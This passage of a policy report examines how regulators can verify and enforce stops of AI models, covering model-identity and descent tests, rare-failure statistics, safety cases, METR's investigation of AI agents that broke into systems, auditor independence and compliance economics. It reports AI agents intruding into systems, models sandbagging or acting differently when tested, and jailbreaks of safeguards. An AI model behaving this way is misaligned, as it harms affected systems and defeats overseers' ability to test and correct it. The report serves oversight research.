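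The researchers also ran the test on services they had set up themselves, where they knew the right answer. The test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest offerings would produce less than one failure on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the eleven failures. Gao and colleagues' test made more mistakes in the same trial, wrongly flagging 4.67% of honest cases and missing 18.67% of substitutions.

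A model could pass the identity test and still perform worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from about 84% on Google's own service to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

### Using the tests to enforce a stop

A customer tests whether a service runs the model it advertises, while a regulator enforcing a stop tests whether the service still runs a model it should have dropped. If a harmless change of settings makes the test report a different model, the customer wrongly accuses an honest provider, but the regulator wrongly clears one that is still running the model it should have dropped.

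Tests often report a different model when only the settings or instructions have changed. Miao and colleagues kept the same model running and changed only its settings or hidden instructions. With large changes, such as an instruction to prefer the last option, the test reported a different model every time for GPT-6 Sol. For some models, even minor changes often had this effect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports on another test, which flagged 78% of real substitutions but also 61% of cases in which only the model's reasoning effort had changed. A provider under a stop order could add a sentence to its model's hidden instructions and might well appear to have replaced the model.

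The regulator can avoid this problem by requiring the provider to name the replacement model and supply a trusted copy of it. The provider then has to show that the answers it serves match the copy's, and any mismatch counts against it, whatever the cause. The shop's supplier could not then pass just by making the old model answer differently.

Reference answers from the forbidden model would still be useful in case the regulator later wants to know what a suspicious service is running, but someone has to collect them before the provider switches the model off. For Miao and colleagues' test, 5,000 answers are enough, and they cost less than a dollar for each of the four models examined.

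A provider might also send only some requests to the forbidden model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when a quantised version answered 20% of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, introduces a test for this problem. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the stated model had written it, adjusts for differences in settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that are still very surprising.

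With 200 requests, this test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments in which another model answered 10% of requests. It raised false alarms in no more than 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest services. In the experiments with short answers, Gao and colleagues' test and a rank-based test detected none of the 10% substitutions. According to *DiFR* (2025), the rank-based test typically compares each answer with 100 answers from a local copy of the model. The new test also never detected the substitution in one experiment, where the substitute was an earlier release of the stated model running on its developer's own platform. When another provider ran the same release, the new test detected it 69% of the time. The new test also requires the stated model's weights, which a regulator may not have.

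Two other recent tests use different signs to identify a model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions among 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services. *AgentProv* (2026) examines which tools an AI agent chooses in a given situation, since text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest provider of agents. It detected the substitution in all 630 model pairs it compared.

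A test can detect a forbidden model only if that model answers at least one of the test's requests. If a provider sends 1 request in 1,000 to the forbidden model, a test with 250 requests misses it about 78% of the time (0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). The provider could also recognise the auditor's requests and send only those to the permitted model, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only when they detected a test. Fifty identical requests to name a colour would be easy to spot unless the auditor mixed them with ordinary ones.

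Cai and colleagues consider protected hardware the strongest answer to such tricks. A secure area of the processor can produce a signed record of the software and weights it has loaded, which customers can check against the approved versions. In a trial with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, using this hardware reduced the number of words processed per second by less than 3%, though users waited 16% longer for the first word. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and providers have to agree to use the hardware. The record covers only the computer that produced it, so the provider could run the forbidden model on another computer for its own staff.

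### Tests of whether one model descends from another

Some FTC orders also cover models developed from the forbidden data or model. If the shop's supplier trains its old model further and sells it under a new name, the regulator has to show where the new model came from. Testing whether the two models give identical answers is little help, because a model derived from the old one could easily pass as a different model. Gao and colleagues could often detect a difference after a single round of further training on 1,000 examples.

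Comparing the weights works much better. Developers usually start training from random numbers, and traces of that start survive in the finished model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models had independent random starts. The test measures how similar the models are and compares the result with the similarity of simulated copies that have no common origin. For example, if two models had independent starts, the probability that they would be more similar than all of 99 simulated pairs is at most 1 in 100.

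The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. The method still worked when one of the models had been trained much further. A variant that doesn't give exact probabilities could also show which parts of a model came from another one, and it still worked after individual layers were retrained. This would be strong evidence against a supplier that had merely modified its old model. But the auditor needs the weights of both models, so someone must have kept the old ones.

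The test can also clear a model that an order would cover. If the supplier trains a new model from a fresh random start on the old model's answers, the new model may have learned nearly everything from the old one, but the two had independent starts. Two models trained separately on the same 10,000 unlawful photos also had independent starts. Training on synthetic faces, the loophole that Whitney and Norman describe, would hide the connection even better. The regulator would then have to rely on training records, emails and witnesses.

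Similar answers can raise suspicion. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family generally gave more similar answers than unrelated models of the same size. But some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were not particularly similar to each other, and two companies can produce similar models by training on similar data. An auditor could use similar answers to decide whose records to request, but they would be weak grounds for ordering a company to delete its model.

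| Claim | Best available test | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data no longer influence the model | Audit of a certified unlearning method, with a check of the model's internal activity | The training process, and both the original and the new model | Whether the company serves the model it submitted, and whether the methods work on very large models |
| Every copy of the weights is gone | No conclusive test, only inspections, logs and destroyed encryption keys | The company's premises, machines and staff | Copies on unlisted drives or in other people's hands |
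| The service no longer runs the model | Comparison of its answers with those of a named replacement, ideally with signed hardware records | Customer accounts, a trusted copy of the replacement and suitable chips | Rare or internal use, and special treatment of test questions |
| A new model does not descend from the old one | Comparison of the two sets of weights | The weights of both models | New models trained from scratch on the old model's answers or on the same data |

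## Tests of whether a system's risks are controlled, and who runs them

A provider can prove that it obeyed a stop order and switched off a forbidden model without showing that the model would be safe to switch back on. To show that, someone has to measure the risk and decide whether it is low enough. Some dangers are too rare for any evaluator to measure directly, and most evaluators see only what the provider lets them see.

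### What a judge can measure

The most direct measure is the error rate under real conditions. In the fictional shop, an inspector would count how often the cameras flag an innocent visitor on an ordinary day, much as the accuracy test in the Rite Aid order requires. This works well for a system with one task and a known right answer. It is harder with a chatbot, because someone first has to decide what counts as an error, and two reviewers may disagree about the same answer.

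To test how well a system's safeguards withstand deliberate attack, testers play the attacker and record how often, or how quickly, they get past them. Error rates among ordinary users reveal little about this. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other.

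The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a clause requiring unbreakable safeguards would have stopped all of them. A more realistic clause could require safeguards to withstand, say, 100 hours of expert attacks without a serious bypass. That threshold can quickly become outdated. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work for many different requests) against the best-defended systems.

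After release, a judge can count incidents among real users, but only those that somebody notices. Suppose a provider finds 12 cases of serious misuse in 10 million conversations. If it tests its monitoring by planting known examples of misuse and catches only 20% of them, the true number is probably closer to 60. Without that test, a low count could result from either a safe system or poor monitoring. Detection can also come late. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible for the July break-in.

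Tests of dangerous abilities have a different weakness, because a model's failure proves much less than its success. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but one that fails might still succeed with better tools or more time. Britain's evaluators called their results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). Some clauses stop a system *if* testers find a danger, and others stop it *unless* testers rule the danger out. The first condition is therefore much easier for testers to establish than the second.

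### The statistics of rare failures

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of occasions, and a tester runs n independent trials. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

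| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Up to 100 |
| 300,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | Up to 10 |

The system may be far safer than its bound, but the trials don't prove it. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials with one failure support only a bound of about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the tester would need about 474 trials in total, with no more than one failure.

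Large tests also need a person or an AI to grade the answers. If a person takes two minutes over each, 300,000 answers take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. An AI grader is much cheaper, but one that misses half the failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 50,000. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, the trials provide no evidence about that kind.

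The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 30 questions ten times each and gets 300 safe answers. The ten answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than ten answers to different questions. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repetitions and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the tester has the equivalent of

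300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 trials,

and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

Trials that differ from real use can mislead even more. Suppose a chatbot gives 3,000 safe answers in English, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for English. If a tenth of real requests are in other languages and the chatbot fails on 5% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, five times the bound. Attackers are a more extreme case, because they search for a request that makes the system fail and then repeat it. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which is one reason the AI Security Institute checks for "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance.

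Whoever decides when to stop testing can influence the result too. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the company runs this test ten times, making a useless repair before each retry, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. A judge who sees only the clean result would take it for good evidence.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers make such choices, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible but leave providers free to make them. Rules for statistical tests could easily go further and require a company to register the number of trials in advance and report every attempt.

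### Safety cases

Trials can't cover a harm that must not happen even once, or one that nobody can safely provoke. Industries with such dangers often use a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. For a chatbot, the main claim might be that it won't help a novice make a biological weapon. The company could argue that the model lacks the knowledge, or that its safeguards keep the knowledge from users.

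A safety case can also reduce the testing needed by combining evidence about separate safeguards. Suppose a dangerous answer reaches a user only if a classifier misses the request and the model then fails to refuse it. After 300 trials of each safeguard without a failure, the company can argue that each fails less than 1% of the time and, if they fail independently, that both fail together less than about 1 time in 10,000. Showing that directly would take 30,000 trials. But if a request in an obscure language defeats both safeguards, the combined failure rate could be close to 1%, so a reviewer should look for such shared weaknesses.

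Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. But safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was already safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and the independent adviser did not check it properly.

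The "strong argument" that Anthropic's policy requires for highly capable models is essentially a safety case. The Nimrod review suggests that such an argument needs a reviewer whose job is to find dangers it has missed, and that calling the reviewer independent isn't enough.

### The possible judges

| Judge | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | Knows its own system best | None, since a stop costs it money | Immediate |
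| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the firm | Weak if the company chooses and pays it | None, unless a law or order gives its findings consequences |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | Often high | Takes no fee, but needs future invitations | None |
| Government institute | By agreement, or through an authority's legal powers | Depends heavily on its budget | Independent of the company, less so of the government | Usually none, though it can advise an authority that has it |
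| Court | Can order both sides to disclose evidence | Low, so it relies on expert witnesses | High | Strong, but usually after a long procedure |

No judge in the table is good at everything, so it makes sense to divide the work. An expert evaluator could run the tests, and a regulator or court could decide what follows from them. But an evaluator without legal powers still has to accept the company's terms for access, and often some of its evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), for example, explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. METR could hardly have learned some of this in any other way, but it was relying on the company's statements about its own model.

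### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what an outside evaluator gets to see. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed on a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16. METR published the report on August 26.

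| | What METR had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Time to check everything they explained |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyse the records | The research model behind about 95% of the agents involved |
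| Questions | Seven, about what happened and why | Any on safeguards, repairs or the extent of the breach |
| Publication | Its own report | A free choice of what to publish |

For the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, found by a broader search. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, METR would have based its conclusions on fewer than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually used.

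METR also tested how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. By the rule of three, even finding all 100 would support only "above 97%", but this kind of check is still much better evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

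The researchers could not read all the transcripts, since many were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents missed data and reported differences that did not exist. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have caught them. A model from another company would have been a better choice for at least some of the work, although it might have made as many honest mistakes.

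METR could not test the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept METR from repeating the situation with small changes to see what had caused the behaviour. A regulator who orders a stop could avoid this problem by requiring the company to keep one secured copy for investigators.

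With these records, METR could identify the models involved, reconstruct the main events and describe the agents' reasoning with moderate confidence. It could not say whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it or whether OpenAI's repairs would work, because those questions were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, which ended on July 13, before the agents intruded into OpenAI's own systems. A judge deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would most have needed answers about the safeguards.

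OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. As a useful protection, METR negotiated the inclusion of a statement at the top on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. According to that statement, OpenAI had not. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and knew a harsh report could discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stands by its conclusions. Few auditors disclose this kind of influence, though readers can't tell how much it softened the wording.

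A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. It can subpoena evidence and publishes its own findings, but it can only recommend changes. Such legal access would have helped METR more than a power to stop OpenAI's models, since its main problem was the limits on what it could examine and publish.

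OpenAI also ran its own investigation. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so the two reports support each other less than their similar timing might suggest.

### Testing by governments

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-resourced of the government institutes discussed here, with more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". It examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 before release, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary. If a company withdrew its cooperation, the institute could still test the public version of a model, but it could no longer find problems before users did.

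The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Twenty-five investigations that each used $400,000 of model access, as METR's did, would take up the whole budget and leave nothing for staff.

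CAISSI also has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its test reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. If the centre published its results, outsiders could compare them with other tests of the same models, which would help to answer the critics.

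*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House framework tests models' hacking abilities. This framework has the same problem, because it is unpublished and outsiders can't tell what a company had to achieve to pass.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 only after negotiations between the EU and the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. Testing could still reveal dangers at that point, but it was too late to prevent the release to those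 partners.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, according to Martino Lena. That would shorten the wait, but inspectors who work beside the same people for years may come to share their views. To limit this risk, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants to another site after at most seven years.

### The agreement to hire auditors

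On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. The six had signed a voluntary accord on AI in September that contained no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
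|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping its promises |

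The commitments set no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies will also hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Because those standards are internal, an auditor may confirm that a company follows its own rules without judging whether they are strict enough. Since the commitments are voluntary, an unfavorable audit would not by itself require anyone to stop a model.

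It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, they left some plants with the usual system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, they also rewarded these auditors for accuracy.

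Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants they audited also reduced their pollution. Because the new rules changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

Under the current promise, each of the six companies hires its own auditors. Checking an AI company's claims a second time may require access to its models, records and staff, whereas a second pollution inspector can measure the same chimney again in a day. The companies could still adopt most of the Gujarat rules by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the auditors and allowing a government institute to repeat some of the tests.

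## What economic theory predicts about compliance

Six AI companies promised to hire auditors by the end of December, and those auditors may find an AI model whose risks nobody can show to be under control. Whether anyone stops the model depends largely on what stopping it would cost compared with the alternatives. Simple economic models with invented numbers can show how these costs interact, but they can't predict what a particular company will do.

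### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a system causes serious harm if it runs for another month, H the cost of that harm, and B the benefit lost if the system stops for the month. Stopping is the better choice if

pH > B.

In the earlier example of a model that might enable an attack, the attack would cost €50 billion (H) and a month offline would cost €300 million (B). A stop is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an attack in that month exceeds B/H, or 0.6%.

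Nobody can measure a chance that small directly. By the rule of three, it would take 500 months without an attack, or nearly 42 years, to show that the monthly chance was below 0.6%. Until an attack happened, proving that the chance was higher would be about as hard. Whatever the true danger, an "if" clause would therefore leave the model online and an "unless" clause would take it offline.

The inequality still helps in choosing between the two clauses, because it needs only a rough average of the plausible estimates. Suppose optimists put the monthly chance at 0.1% and pessimists put it at 5%. If a regulator thinks the pessimists have a 20% chance of being right, the average is

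0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%,

so the model should stop. The break-even point is about 10%. A regulator can believe that the pessimists are probably wrong and still have good reason to follow their advice.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. If the pessimists claimed a 50% chance of an attack, the regulator would have to stop the model even if it thought they had only about a 1% chance of being right, and a competitor might supply such a figure to get the model stopped. Critics also argue that precautionary rules fail a cost-benefit test because they give up the gains from new technology. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) replies that cost-benefit analysis can favour caution when AI systems are closely connected to other systems, since failures can spread. These connections raise H, but they also raise B if hospitals and banks depend on the model.

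A policy of stopping models can be justified even when its wrongful stops are expensive. Suppose ten models raise the same doubts, but two have a 5% monthly chance of enabling an attack and the other eight have a 0.1% chance. Stopping all ten for a month costs €3 billion and prevents €5.4 billion in expected harm. The eight mistaken stops cost €2 billion more than the expected harm they prevent, so a test that reliably identified the two dangerous models would be worth up to €200 million per model tested. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) likewise considers such information very valuable and finds very little investment in obtaining it.

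A stop can also give developers time to learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The company can't undo an increase in scale, so restraint now preserves the option of halting later. In this model, a cap on scale that is adjusted as evidence arrives gives the best worst-case guarantee. The model includes only one company, so it leaves out pressure from rivals.

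The time helps little unless safety research makes progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without further protection, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. This would take about 17 of the 30 months available if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

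One policy that does keep them leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These figures depend on one forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

### Corrections short of a shutdown

A provider often has more than two choices. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of response to a dangerous model already in use: restricting certain users, limiting how often people can use it, removing or filtering some capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down.

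Suppose a filter prevents 80% of the expected harm and reduces the benefit by 10%, or €30 million a month. The table shows the sum of expected harm and lost benefit for each choice, in millions of euros.

| Monthly chance of an attack | Keep running | Add the filter | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 40 | 300 |
| 0.6% | 300 | 90 | 300 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 230 | 300 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 530 | 300 |

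The filter is the cheapest choice until the chance of an attack reaches about 2.7%. But if attackers learn to get past it so that it prevents only half the harm, its cost at a 2% chance of attack rises to €530 million, and a shutdown is cheaper. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional scenarios, attackers defeat a company's filters faster than it can repair them, so it withdraws the model.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild corrections and a high one for a shutdown. Some triggers may have to be automatic, because software can fail faster than people can react. In 2012, a software failure cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But an automatic trigger that is too sensitive takes safe models offline, and staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore them.

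Shutting down a model also becomes more expensive as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built on either. A fallback, such as an older model, reduces the cost. If the fallback preserved two-thirds of the benefit in the example, a one-month shutdown would cost €100 million and would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack was at least 0.2%.

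### Whether a company obeys an order

The company that has to stop bears much of the cost, while other people would suffer most of the harm. If it cares only about money, it will obey when

qF > G,

where q is the chance that it has to pay the penalty, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from continuing. Take the EU's maximum fine of €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the chance of detection is 20% and a fine always follows, the expected cost is €120 million. If the forbidden model earns €50 million a month, defiance pays after about two and a half months, unless the chance of detection rises in the meantime.

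A court or regulator could also take away the gain, a type of remedy that Utsunomiya and colleagues discuss for unlawfully trained models. The company then keeps G only if it escapes detection, so it obeys when qF > (1 − q)G.

| Chance of detection | Largest gain that the €600 million fine deters | Largest gain deterred if the company also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €120 million | €150 million |
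| 50% | €300 million | €600 million |
| 80% | €480 million | €2.4 billion |

Taking away what a company gains from a violation adds little deterrence when detection is unlikely. Cheap tests that identify which model a public service is running can raise the chance of detection, but they don't help when the company uses the model only internally.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If a company that obeys still has a 5% chance of a wrongful fine, defiance raises its risk by only 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%, and the fine deters gains of up to €90 million instead of €120 million. Authorities must also be able to collect. Clearview's expected cost from fines that European regulators couldn't collect was close to zero. A company also can't pay more than it owns, and insurance would cover only a small part of a very large claim. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which examines markets for expert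 services, puts the available insurance for AI liability at roughly $10 million to $25 million per risk.

The inequality omits several reasons to obey. If the company earns €1 billion a year in the EU and would lose that market for a year if caught, a 20% chance of detection adds €200 million to the expected cost of defiance, more than the fine does. Customers and employees may leave a company that defies a regulator. Managers who face prosecution may obey even when defiance would profit the shareholders. Many companies also obey because the law requires it. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may care little about a fine imposed five years later.

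A company can formally comply with a testing rule and still exploit the test's errors. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* shows that providers may deliberately submit bad models if they know how often a test wrongly passes them. If a restart test passes 5% of unsafe models, each attempt costs €2 million, and a pass is worth €100 million, an attempt returns €5 million on average, €3 million more than it costs. To deter such attempts, the regulator would have to reduce the error rate below 2% or make failure cost more.

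### Whether a promise to pause holds

A company usually faces no fine for breaking its own policy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that abandoning it is impossible or costly. By that definition, a promise that a company can revise at little cost is hardly a commitment. The table shows why keeping such a promise can be expensive. Each cell gives company A's profit, then company B's, in millions of euros, adjusted for the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

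| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 800, 800 | 200, 1,000 |
| A continues | 1,000, 200 | 500, 500 |

Both companies do better if both pause than if both continue. But each earns €200 million more by continuing if the other pauses, and €300 million more if the other continues. Two companies that care only about profit will therefore both continue. If only A keeps its promise to pause, it earns €200 million. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid this outcome when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026.

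The table leaves out what a pause might achieve politically. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and could have prompted others to act.

A penalty on any company that continues after a trigger changes the result:

| Expected penalty | Continuing while the rival pauses, compared with pausing | Continuing while the rival continues, compared with pausing | Result |
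|---|---|---|---|
| €120 million | 880 against 800 | 380 against 200 | Both continue |
| €250 million | 750 against 800 | 250 against 200 | Either both pause or both continue |
| €350 million | 650 against 800 | 150 against 200 | Both pause |

The €600 million fine with a 20% chance of detection corresponds to the first row and doesn't change what either company does. The chance of detection would have to exceed one-third before a joint pause could last, and one-half before pausing became the better choice regardless of what the rival did. A company could produce the same effect by depositing money that it would lose if it continued. However, if the penalty applies only to A because B is abroad, A pauses and B takes the market.

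In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. The same pattern appears in published models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a model in which two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety measures improve at a steady rate. At low risk, both companies race. At high risk, they can hold back, and mutual racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome can last. In one example, safety improves half as fast as a racing company's capabilities. A leader that slows down against a rival that always races then loses about 1.5% of its expected profit, which is enough to keep both racing.

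In this model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth by holding back. But they can't speed up that progress themselves, and they count only their own losses from a disaster.

The risk may have to be very high before companies hold back. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always develop safely each expect 59 points. A company that alone develops unsafely expects 121.6 points if it avoids disaster, and otherwise gets nothing. Joint restraint is therefore stable only if the chance of disaster is at least

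1 − 59 / 121.6 ≈ 51.5%.

This figure depends on the size of the prize, and it assumes that neither company reacts to what the other does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It finds that a pause can serve a state's own interest if the state considers losing control of AI bad enough compared with losing the race. In one of the paper's four outcomes, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it, so fear of catastrophe on one side alone is not enough to make both pause.

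### Shared triggers and detection

Companies can also make their promises depend on each other. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) propose that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work too. The developers then analyse the danger, add safeguards and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law.

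In the payoff table, a shared trigger aims to move both companies directly to the cell with €800 million each. It holds without a fine if each company resumes work on discovering that the other has cheated, and discovery is quick. Suppose the pause lasts a year and the cheating company goes undiscovered for a fraction d of it. It earns at the higher rate until discovery and at the racing rate afterwards, so cheating doesn't pay if

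1,000d + 500(1 − d) < 800.

This gives d < 0.6, or discovery within about seven months. The real limit is probably shorter, because a lead gained by cheating remains after the cheating is discovered. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that secretly races for six months, while its rival and safety advance at half speed, gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

Faster detection can have drawbacks. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can stop only once and may not trust each other to be rational. With little trust, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make the outcome worse, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

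Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Such evaluators could discover secret work long before it led to a product. But Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, and Alaga and Schuett raise a similar concern about competition law. Regulators might object because the extra profit from a joint pause shown in the table could come from weaker competition as well as from a lower risk of disaster, and it leaves out the cost to customers who pay higher prices. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Having an independent judge decide whether the trigger has been met would partly answer this objection.

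### The incentive not to look for danger

A duty to stop after finding a danger can discourage a company from looking for one. Suppose a test costs €1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a real danger. If the company leaves the danger in place, it expects to pay €100 million in damages. A filter costs €30 million and reduces those damages to €20 million, while a full stop costs €300 million and avoids them.

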